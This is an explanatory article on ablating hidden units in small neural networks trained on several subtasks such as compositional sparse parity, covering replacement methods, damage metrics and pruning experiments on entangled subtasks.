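# Neuron ablation and selectivity in small networks trained on several subtasks

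## What does it mean to ablate a unit in a network that does several subtasks?

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and measuring how much worse the network performs. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a small region of an animal's brain in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. In an artificial network, the disabled part can be as small as a single hidden neuron, or unit. If the network has learned several subtasks (different rules for getting from an input to an output), each ablation gives a separate result for each subtask. The unit might matter to only one subtask or to all of them, and observing the intact network's correct answers usually won't show which.

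### The network

The simplest network for this purpose is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU unit is therefore silent on some inputs and active on others. The output is one more weighted sum, this time over the units. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, write an MLP with one hidden layer of m units like this:

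hⱼ(x) = ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x) + b_out

Here wⱼ is the list of unit j's incoming weights, bⱼ is its bias, hⱼ(x) is its activity on input x, and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer's activities are the inputs to the second.

The weights start as random numbers, so the network's first answers are worthless. The loss is a single number for how far the answers are from the correct ones, averaged over a batch of examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody assigns jobs to units, so any division of labour in the finished network results from this process and can differ from one training run to the next. The seed is the random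 number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two seeds give two different trained networks even when everything else is the same. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that the time a network took to learn its task depended heavily on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it drew.

### Several subtasks in one network

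A network trained on several subtasks can have separate outputs for each one. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained an MLP on five arithmetic rules at once: a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b). For every input pair, the network produced all five answers, each in its own block of output. The parity problems below instead use a single output and a few extra inputs that signal which rule applies.

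The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the sparse parity problem, which Barak and colleagues studied, the input is a string of n random bits and the label is the parity of just k of them. The k positions stay the same throughout, but the network has to find them from examples. Near misses earn nothing here. A guess that uses the wrong set of positions, even a set that is wrong by a single bit, agrees with the label exactly half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. (This is awkward for learning, but handy for ablation, since a network that loses track of one relevant bit drops all the way to chance.)

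Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, created multitask sparse parity by putting control bits in front of the task bits. Each subtask has its own control bit and its own subset of k task bits. Exactly one control bit is on in any input, and the label is the parity of that subtask's subset. Their main experiments used 500 subtasks over 100 task bits, with k=3, and the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The overall loss is an average of the subtask losses weighted by frequency, as Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) set out explicitly in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. A network could therefore become unable to do the rarest subtask with almost no change in its overall loss, so the effects of an ablation have to be measured on each subtask separately.

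*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extends the 2023 problem to compositional multitask sparse parity (CMSP). In CMSP, the subsets must not overlap, and several control bits can be on at once. When several are on, the label is the parity of all the bits in their subsets. An input is called atomic if one control bit is on and composite if more than one is.

A small case with m=3 subtasks, n=9 task bits and k=3 bits per subtask is easy to work by hand. Let subtask A own task bits 1, 4 and 8, let B own bits 2, 5 and 6, and let C own bits 3, 7 and 9. Take the task bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 and vary only the control bits:

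| Control bits (A B C) | Kind | Task bits that count | Their values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | atomic | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | atomic | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | composite | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

In the first row, two of the three relevant bits are on, an even number, so the label is 0. In the composite row, three of the six are on, an odd number, so the label is 1. Because the subsets do not overlap, a quicker way to get the composite label is to add the parities of A and B modulo 2. Here A gives 0 and B gives 1, so the label is 1.

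A network can use the same shortcut, computing the atomic parities in its first hidden layer and combining them in its second. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark offer this as one explanation for why training on atomic subtasks helps networks learn their composite. They trained 40 networks, identical except for the seed, on four atomic subtasks and the composite of all four, and 27 learned the composite. When they left the atomic inputs out of the training data, none of 40 did. If the explanation is right, the composite subtask depends on the computations for its atomic subtasks, so an ablation that hurts an atomic subtask should also hurt the composite.

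### What the ablation changes

A forward pass computes a network's output from an input, layer by layer, with the weights fixed. Ablating unit j means setting its activation hⱼ(x) to zero on every input during the forward pass, regardless of the unit's weighted sum. The weights keep their trained values, and the network is not trained further before the test.

Researchers remove a unit's contribution in slightly different ways. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark remove its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, zeroed only the incoming weights, which was enough because their network had no biases. If a positive bias had been left in place, the unit would have kept sending a constant signal. Instead of setting a unit's activity to zero, researchers can replace it with its average, which *Unboxing the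 Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, lists as the other usual option.

In a network with one hidden layer, ablating unit j changes the output by exactly −aⱼhⱼ(x), as the formula above shows. This change is zero on any input where the unit was already inactive. In a network with two hidden layers, removing a first-layer unit shifts the weighted sum of every second-layer unit that received its signal. Some of those units may switch on or off as a result, so the only way to learn the effect on the output is to run the ablated network.

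### The table of damages

Ablating each unit separately and testing every subtask each time gives a table with one row per unit and one column per subtask. Each entry, called a damage, is the change in loss or accuracy on that subtask when that unit is ablated. A unit's row is its damage profile.

Two networks built by hand, with no training involved, show how different such tables can look. Both solve the atomic subtasks A, B and C from the example above. Both also rely on the same trick for computing the parity of three bits with ReLU units. If s is the number of those bits that are on, then

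parity = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s−1) + 2·ReLU(s−2)

which comes to 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3.

The first network has one hidden layer of nine units, three for each subtask. Units A1, A2 and A3 compute the three terms of the formula from A's bits. Their biases are low enough that all three stay silent unless A's control bit is on, and the units for B and C follow the same pattern. If the network answers 1 whenever its output exceeds one half, the accuracy each subtask loses, in percentage points, is:

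| Ablated unit | Subtask A | Subtask B | Subtask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| C3 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

The damage falls in blocks. Each of these is a dedicated unit: its ablation damages one subtask and spares the rest.

The second network does the selecting first and the counting afterwards. Its first hidden layer has one unit per task bit, active only when that bit and the matching control bit are both on. Its second hidden layer has just three units, P, Q and R, which add up whatever arrives from the first layer and apply the parity formula to the total. They do the counting for every subtask:

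| Ablated unit | Subtask A | Subtask B | Subtask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| R | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

P, Q and R are shared units, meaning that ablating any one of them damages several subtasks. The first-layer units of this network are still dedicated, so only part of its full table looks like this. In the most extreme case, every row of the table would look like this.

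The ablations show that one network has separate machinery for each subtask and the other does not. Testing the intact networks on atomic inputs cannot show this difference, because both produce the correct output for every one.

Composite subtasks slightly complicate the word "dedicated". Suppose the second network gets a few more counting units so that it can handle composite inputs. Ablating a first-layer unit for one of A's bits would then damage A and every composite that includes A. It would be odd to call that unit shared in the same sense as P, so a unit still counts as dedicated if ablating it damages only one family of related subtasks. In one of their CMSP experiments, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark built two such families into the training data, each with three atomic subtasks and the composite of those three. The resulting table has eight columns, and the obvious place to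 look for a boundary is between the two families.

Networks trained by gradient descent need not produce tables as clean as these. Meyes and colleagues trained a small MLP, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, to recognise handwritten digits. The columns here are the ten digits, which are classes within one task rather than separate rules, but the measurement is the same. Ablating unit 12 in the first layer lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 on 6 and 8, and by under 10 on the others. Unit 19 mattered mostly for the digit 1. Ablating unit 6 had little effect on any digit and lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

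### Responding to a subtask and mattering to it

A unit can be active only on subtask A and still contribute little or nothing to it, so recording activity is not a substitute for ablation. Ablating unit j changes the output by −aⱼhⱼ(x), which depends on the outgoing weight aⱼ as much as on the activity hⱼ(x). Suppose we add to the first hand-built network a copy of A1 with its outgoing weight set to zero. The copy responds to subtask A exactly as A1 does, but ablating it does no damage. Even among units that do contribute, activity is only a rough guide to how much depends on them. A1, A2 and A3 are all active only on subtask A, yet the damage from ablating them ranges from 12.5 to 50 points.

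The five-rule network of Shi and colleagues makes the gap plainer still. Each input there had all five answers, so a unit's activity on an input is the same number whichever rule one has in mind, and it cannot favour one rule over another. A unit in the last hidden layer could nevertheless send nearly all of its signal to one rule's block of outputs, and then its ablation would damage that rule and spare the other four. (Shi and colleagues themselves silenced single weights, not whole units.)

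Neuroscientists' strongest evidence that two functions rely on separate mechanisms is a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A and spares B while another impairs B and spares A. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that researchers usually rely on a proxy instead: selectivity, or how unequally a neuron responds to different functions. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) attributes the field's old attachment to clearly tuned neurons partly to the technical limits on recording neural activity. Artificial networks don't have those limits, so one can measure both a unit's responses and the damage caused by ablating it.

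Whether one can measure the effect of ablating every unit on every subtask depends on the network's size. A CMSP network with two hidden layers of 128 units needs 256 ablations, and with five subtasks the full table has 1,280 entries. For language models, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark instead estimated the damage from ablating each unit. In toy problems, the experimenter also defines the subtasks, so the table's columns are known in advance. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, chose parity for their experiments partly because its component rules are known exactly.

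## How is the damage from an ablation measured?

To compute each number in a damage table, a researcher has to choose what value to substitute for the unit's activity, how to score the network's answers, whether to keep the sign of the change, how to put subtasks of unequal difficulty on one scale, and how many inputs to test. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that results depend on choices like these, which researchers often leave implicit. The wrong choice can make a dedicated unit look shared, and a network of four units is small enough to show how.

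### A four-unit network

The network has two subtasks, A and B, with two inputs each. The target is 1 for A+ and B+, and −1 for A− and B−. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

| | A+ | A− | B+ | B− | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |

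On A+, unit 1 contributes 2 and unit 3 contributes −1, so the output is 1. All four outputs equal their targets. The error on a subtask is the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the subtask's two inputs. The baseline error is therefore zero, and the damage from an ablation equals the ablated network's error.

Zeroing unit 1 drops the output on A+ from 1 to −1, which gives a squared error of 4. The output on A− doesn't change, so the damage to A is the average of 4 and 0, or 2. The damage to B is 0. Zeroing unit 2 causes damage of 0 to A and 2 to B. Zeroing unit 3 raises every output by 1, which causes damage of 1 to each subtask. Unit 4 has the strongest response, but ablating it does nothing because its outgoing weight is zero. So far, units 1 and 2 look dedicated and unit 3 looks shared.

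### What takes the place of the activity

Replacing unit 1's activity with its mean over all four inputs, 0.5, changes the outputs to −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The output misses its target by 1.5 on A+ and by 0.5 on A−, so the damage to A is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25. It misses by 0.5 on both B+ and B−, so the damage to B is 0.25, and unit 1 seems to affect B even though it is dedicated to A.

Unit 1 sends nothing on B inputs in the intact network. The damage to B comes entirely from the 0.5 that the experimenter put there. In a network like this one, with zero baseline error and a linear output, replacing a unit's activity with a constant c does the following damage to a subtask:

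damage = (outgoing weight)² × [variance of the activity within the subtask + (mean activity within the subtask − c)²]

For unit 1 on subtask A, the variance and the mean are both 1. Setting c to 0 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and setting it to 0.5 gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. On subtask B, the variance and the mean are both 0, so the result is c². *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Zeroing a head removes both its average output and the variation around that average, while replacing its output with the mean removes only the variation.

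An obvious fix is to use the unit's mean activity within the subtask being tested. For unit 1, that mean is 1 on A and 0 on B, and the damages are 1 and 0. But this fix can miss units that only signal which rule applies, and these are important in a network that has to choose among rules. If a unit's activity is 1 on every A input and 0 on every B input, its subtask mean equals its real activity, so the ablation changes nothing.

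Researchers can also use the unit's activity on some other input, drawn at random (resample ablation). If the draw covers all four inputs, unit 1 receives a 2 one time in four and a 0 otherwise, and the average damages are 2 and 1. Here are all the results together, with the damage to A first in each pair:

| Replacement value | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
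| Mean over all inputs | 1.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 1.25 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mean over the tested subtask | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Random input from either subtask | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Random input from the tested subtask | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The choice of replacement matters most for unit 3, which always outputs −1. Zeroing it hurts both subtasks, but every other replacement leaves its output unchanged and does no damage. In *Skeletonization*, an early paper on trimming units from networks, Mozer and Smolensky observed that a bias on the next layer could replace a unit with roughly constant activity. Whether unit 3 counts as shared depends on what "shared" means, because both subtasks need its −1 but that constant carries no information.

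The methods in the table therefore measure different things. Zeroing shows what happens if the unit falls silent and nothing compensates, which is also what someone who wants to delete units permanently needs to know. Replacing the unit's activation with its overall mean measures the damage from making the unit ignore its input, including which subtask the input belongs to. Using the subtask mean instead measures only the damage from losing the variation within a subtask. Resampling measures how badly the network does when the unit sends a realistic signal from a different input.

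### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) derive the replacement value by asking how well the model could do on a subtask without the component if everything else stayed fixed. They argue that a replacement can hurt performance in two ways. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect a researcher usually wants to measure, and it can also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting false information.

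Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the sensible answer is 50:50, and the loss is modest. If the component is instead given its value from the other input, the classifier assigns all probability to the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's activity with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss on the subtask. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is the average of theirs, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. When the rest of the network is linear and the loss is a squared error, the best constant is the subtask mean. Optimal ablation fitted to each subtask therefore gives damages of 1 and 0 for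 unit 1 in the four-unit network. When later layers contain ReLU units, the mean can be a poor choice, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search for a better constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure with up to 1,000 training steps per component.

The measured damage can differ greatly between methods. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in the language model GPT-2-small and measured the damage on sentences that the model had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean replacement and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute all of the other methods' excess damage to spoofing. This follows from their definition, because the best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements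 do.

They consider zeroing a fair measure of deletion only in networks trained with dropout. Dropout zeroes randomly chosen units during training, so the rest of the network learns to treat a zero as missing information. But dropout also favors spreading the same computation over several units, which makes each unit look less important.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

An effect like unit 3's also appeared, on a larger scale, in image models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studied registers, extra slots that some image models use to store general information about a picture. Zeroing the registers cut classification accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points. But when the registers were replaced with their mean values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the values from a different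 image, performance on classification and two other tasks stayed within about one point of the intact model. Performance therefore depended on having register-like values in those slots, but not on the information about that particular image.

Mean replacement does not always preserve accuracy, however. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to a different slot, which summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as under zeroing, so that slot's content did matter.

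Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in the image classifiers they studied in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. One reason is that zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, while the mean may be a value the unit never takes. Unit 1 in the example is at zero on three of the four inputs and never at its mean of 0.5.

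Rankings and broad patterns seem to change less between ablation methods than the sizes of the effects do. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component of GPT-2-small had the largest effect under zeroing, mean replacement and swapped values, but the size of the effect depended on the method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of the neurons most relevant to each of several domains. In one domain, zeroing lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and mean replacement by 6.2. In another, zeroing lowered it by 6.2 points and mean replacement by 8.0. Under both methods, ablating a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by well under one point, so the conclusion that the neurons were specialised did not depend on which method was used.

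The ablation method sometimes also changes how components rank by damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well damage from single ablations identifies backup attention heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zeroing and 0.753 with mean replacement.

### Loss, accuracy or change in output

Accuracy changes only when an output crosses the decision boundary. Suppose the four-unit network answers 1 when its output is above zero and −1 otherwise. Replacing unit 1 with its overall mean then lowers accuracy on A by 50 points but doesn't change accuracy on B, because the outputs on B shift by 0.5 without changing sign. Accuracy therefore leaves out the spurious damage to B, but it also leaves out some real damage. Zeroing unit 3 moves the outputs to 2, 0, 2 and 0, and all four answers are still correct, so a damage profile of (1, 1) in squared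 error becomes (0, 0) in accuracy.

Loss measures these smaller shifts, but it also measures changes in confidence that never alter an answer, so a researcher who cares about what the network gets right may still prefer accuracy.

A third method measures how far the output moves, regardless of the correct answers. Shi and colleagues did this with their five-rule network, recording the change in each rule's block of outputs when they silenced a weight. Li and Janson likewise score the ablated model against the intact model's predictions. No ablation can look beneficial by this measure, because the intact model already matches its own predictions perfectly. The method is suited to explaining what the network does, including its mistakes, while comparison with the correct labels is better for finding out what the network needs to perform well.

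### The ablation score and its gradient approximation

The simplest definition of damage keeps its sign. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, so a negative number means that the network does better without it. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues use the absolute value instead. Their ablation score for a unit is

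s = | E[ L(intact network) − L(ablated network) ] |

where L is the loss on one example and E is the average over the examples of a subtask. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to remove the units that a subtask would miss least. But the score hides whether removal hurt or helped.

A fifth unit shows what goes missing. Give it an activity of 1 on B+ and 0 elsewhere, with an outgoing weight of 0.5. It pushes the output on B+ to 1.5 and so creates an error of 0.125 on subtask B. Zeroing it removes that error. The signed damage is −0.125 and the ablation score is 0.125, exactly the score of a unit that did an equal amount of good. Such units do occur in practice: Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, note that removing some units from a trained network lowers its loss. (They square the change, which loses the sign too.)

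Effects can also vanish because the ablation score takes the absolute value after averaging. A unit that helps on half of a subtask's inputs and hurts equally on the other half therefore scores zero.

When measuring every damage directly is too expensive, Michaud and colleagues use a linear estimate, which they call an attribution score:

ŝ = | Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) × (−θᵢ) |

The sum runs over the weights θᵢ that belong to the unit. Each derivative ∂L/∂θᵢ is the slope of the average loss with respect to that weight, and −θᵢ is the change that would bring the weight to zero. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly. One gradient computation gives the slopes for every unit, so five subtasks need only five gradient computations, however many units the network has.

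The estimate fails in the four-unit network. The squared error is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is zero in every direction. Every unit therefore gets an attribution score of 0, even though zeroing unit 1 raises the error by 2.

Mozer and Smolensky encountered this problem in the 1980s. They trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a general rule, covering 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the single exception. With squared error, the gradient estimate of relevance was slightly higher for the exception unit (0.033) than for the rule unit (0.029). The network had learned the exception last, so the exception accounted for most of the remaining error and therefore most of the slope. Measuring relevance with absolute error, whose slope does not shrink near the target, gave 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

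Another remedy is to include the curvature of the loss. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) treats the slope term as negligible in a trained network and keeps only the curvature term. This is exact for the four-unit network. As unit 1's activity falls from full strength to zero, the squared error on A is a quadratic function of that activity, and the curvature term gives a damage of 2.

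The accuracy of gradient estimates varies widely in larger networks. In image classifiers, Molchanov and colleagues report a rank correlation above 93% between estimated and measured importance. In a language model with about a billion weights, Michaud and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms of the estimated and true scores for single neurons. For dimensions of the residual stream, the channel that every layer reads from and writes to, the correlation was 0.05, so the estimates were practically useless.

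How well gradients predict the effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods which predict the effect of swapped-in values well do much less well for zeroing. Gradients are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), gradient-based predictions of single ablations in language models had the correct sign far more often than predictions from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Taking the absolute value of a gradient-based prediction discards this sign.

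### Unequal subtasks and sampling noise

A loss of 0.2 may be trivial on one subtask and total failure on another, so dividing each increase in loss by the loss from guessing makes the damage easier to compare. Suppose guessing gives a loss of 2 on subtask A and 0.2 on subtask B, and an ablation raises the loss by exactly those amounts. Both ratios are 1, and the network now does no better than guessing on either subtask. Judged by the raw increases alone, the ablated unit would seem to work mainly for A.

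Researchers often report accuracy after an ablation relative to the intact network's accuracy on the same subtask. Shi and colleagues do so when they test parts of their network, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports the damage to language models as a share of baseline accuracy. For parity, the measure must also account for chance, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A network that falls from 100% to 50% has lost all its skill at parity, but as a share of baseline the loss is only half. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the difference between baseline and chance gives 1 for total loss, whatever the number of possible answers. If the intact network never learned a subtask, there is no such difference to divide by, and the subtask's column is best left out.

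The four-unit network has only four possible inputs, so its damages are exact. A parity subtask with 18 task bits has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible inputs, of which Michaud and colleagues sampled 2,000 to estimate their scores. With that many samples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Testing the intact and ablated networks on the same inputs makes the measured damage more precise, because the effect of drawing easy or hard examples largely cancels out. Parodi and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing their test examples, which gave a 95% interval of 34.8 to 38.3 points for the 36.6-point drop.

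Taking the absolute value of the damage makes noise a bigger problem. A useless unit's signed damages scatter around zero and average out over repeated tests, but their absolute values are all positive, so the average stays above zero.

### Counting the subtasks a unit damages

With many units and subtasks, it helps to compress each damage profile into a single number for how widely the damage spreads. If d₁, d₂, … are a unit's damages on each subtask, the effective number of subtasks damaged is

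N = (d₁ + d₂ + …)² / (d₁² + d₂² + …)

Political scientists count the "effective number" of parties in a parliament in the same way, so that a tiny party barely adds to the total. Damage to a single subtask gives N = 1, and equal damage to n subtasks gives N = n. For the profiles in the worked network:

| Profile | Where it comes from | Calculation | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | unit 1, zeroed | 4 / 4 | 1 |
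| (1, 1) | unit 3, zeroed | 4 / 2 | 2 |
| (1.25, 0.25) | unit 1, overall mean | 2.25 / 1.625 | about 1.4 |

Unit 1's N rises from 1 to about 1.4 when only the replacement value changes. Comparing N between two studies therefore requires first checking how each one ablated its units.

A cruder alternative is to use a cut-off. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) counts a filter (an image network's counterpart to a unit) as specialised if one task accounts for more than half of its total importance. The result is easy to interpret, but with two tasks nearly every filter counts as specialised, because a split of 51 to 49 is enough.

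N does not measure total damage. In the second hand-built network above, ablating counting unit P does 50 points of damage to every subtask and ablating counting unit R does 12.5, yet both have N = 3. N is undefined for a unit whose ablation does no damage, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, sampling noise can make such a unit look broadly shared. If its measured damages on ten subtasks are pure noise, their absolute values give an N of between six and seven on average. Computing N only for units whose total damage exceeds a set minimum avoids this.

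Negative values also distort N. If an ablation hurts one subtask and helps another equally, its profile is (1, −1) and N = 0. Taking absolute values first gives N = 2, which is a sensible count of the subtasks affected but not of those damaged.

N also doesn't show which subtasks are damaged. If ablating a unit does equal damage to an atomic parity subtask and to one composite that contains it, N = 2. N is also 2 if the ablation does equal damage to two unrelated subtasks, even though the first unit is dedicated to one family and the second is shared.

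## How does damage spread across subtasks in networks trained without a sparsity penalty?

Small networks trained on several subtasks without a sparsity penalty often contain units whose ablation damages many subtasks, including subtasks unrelated to each other. How far the damage spreads varies a lot between training runs. The most direct evidence comes from Michaud and colleagues' CMSP networks (the parity networks with control bits), which learned two separate families of subtasks.

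### Two families in one network

The networks have two hidden layers and learn eight subtasks, which form two families. One contains the atomic subtasks {0}, {1} and {2} and their composite, {0,1,2}. The other contains {3}, {4}, {5} and {3,4,5}. Each atomic subtask has its own three of the 18 task bits, so the two families share no task bits. A network could handle them with two separate sets of units whose signals combine only at the output.

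Without a sparsity penalty, the loss depends only on the network's answers, so training doesn't reward any particular arrangement of units. Michaud and colleagues drew the connections of one trained network and saw a dense web with no obvious structure. They then computed an ablation score for every unit on every subtask, and some units scored high on most of the eight subtasks, across both families.

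The published scores don't show how common such units are. Michaud and colleagues plotted them for one network and gave no summary statistic, such as the share of units that affect both families. The plots establish little more than that broadly shared units exist in that network. The scores also don't show whether ablation raised or lowered the loss.

### Damage within a family

Some damage would spread across subtasks even if the two families shared no units. If the second hidden layer combines atomic parities from the first, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, any unit that subtask {0} relies on also matters to subtask {0,1,2}.

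This explanation even predicts how large the composite damage should be. Suppose an ablation makes the network get the parity of {0} wrong on a fraction e₀ of inputs and leaves the other parities intact. One wrong parity always flips the composite answer, so the network gets {0,1,2} wrong on the same fraction e₀. If the ablation also corrupts the parity of {1} on a fraction e₁ of inputs, the two errors cancel whenever they coincide:

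composite error = e₀(1 − e₁) + e₁(1 − e₀)

If e₀ and e₁ are both 12.5% and the two errors are independent, the composite error is about 21.9%. Independence is a reasonable assumption if each error depends only on its own subtask's random bits. A composite column that follows this formula would be good evidence that the network reuses its atomic parities. If an ablation ruined {0} but left {0,1,2} intact, the network would have to be computing the composite another way.

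In the experiment with four atomic subtasks and a 16-bit composite, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite. So did 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer, even though they have no second layer in which to combine finished parities. Widening the single layer from 128 to 361 units gave these networks about as many weights as the deeper ones but didn't help, and 16 of 40 succeeded. The shallow networks learned more slowly, which supports the two-stage explanation, but they did better than networks trained on composite inputs alone. Michaud and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit of atomic training comes from something other than combining early results in later layers.

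Damage across families is more informative, because nothing about the problem requires any unit to serve both. The effective number of subtasks damaged, N, doesn't capture this distinction. Here are four invented damage profiles, with 1 for a complete loss of the subtask. The cross-family ratio is the total damage to the less damaged family divided by the total damage to the other:

| What the unit serves | {0}, {1}, {2}, {0,1,2} | {3}, {4}, {5}, {3,4,5} | N | Cross-family ratio |
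|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask {0} and its composite | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The whole first family | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| {0}, {3} and their composites | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1 |

A unit that serves one whole family and a unit that serves part of each family both have N = 4, but only the second unit is evidence against a clean division between the families. The distribution of this ratio across all units, excluding those whose ablation does almost no damage, would provide the summary missing from the published plots.

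### Pruning one family away

Michaud and colleagues also tested whether they could keep {0,1,2} while deleting {3,4,5}. The test went as follows:

1. Ablate each unit separately and score it on {0,1,2} alone, using 2,000 samples.
2. Remove units for good, starting with the lowest scores.
3. Train the pruned network for 1,000 more steps on {0,1,2}, with 5,000 samples per step.
4. Find the heaviest pruning from which {0,1,2} still recovers to 98% accuracy, and check whether a little training can bring back {3,4,5} at that point too.

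The extra training matters because accuracy fell quickly as soon as units were gone. It is also too short, according to Michaud and colleagues, for a network to learn the composite from scratch without atomic examples. If accuracy returns, part of the old mechanism must have survived the pruning. (Their from-scratch failures, in which none of 40 networks succeeded within two billion samples, involved a 16-bit composite. The composite here has nine bits and is easier, but the retraining uses only five million samples.)

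In many of the networks, some of the accuracy on {3,4,5} came back. Michaud and colleagues call such subtasks entangled, meaning that removing units cannot delete one and keep the other. If the two families used separate units, this procedure would remove {3,4,5} and keep {0,1,2}. A unit that serves only {3,4,5} does no damage to {0,1,2} when ablated, so it would score near zero and be removed early. Only the units that matter to {0,1,2} would be left, and the network could not rebuild {3,4,5} from them.

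They repeated the test with five seeds at each of five widths. In some networks, pruning as much as possible while preserving {0,1,2} also permanently removed {3,4,5}. In others, {3,4,5} partly recovered. They describe entanglement as "highly seed-dependent" and show the curves for each network, but don't report how many networks had each outcome. So the same architecture trained on the same problem can produce a network in which the two families share units or one in which they are separable.

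Subtasks that appear entangled may still be separable. The procedure scores each unit once, in the intact network, so the scores can be misleading if several units back each other up. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of choosing units might separate subtasks that their simple ranking could not.

Their experiments with other networks are less informative about how damage spreads, because the researchers measured performance only on the subtask they wanted to keep. They pruned a digit classifier with 1,200 units in each hidden layer so that it would handle only even digits, and networks with fewer than 25 hidden units still reached 97% accuracy. This shows how few units the even digits need, but not whether those units also served the odd digits.

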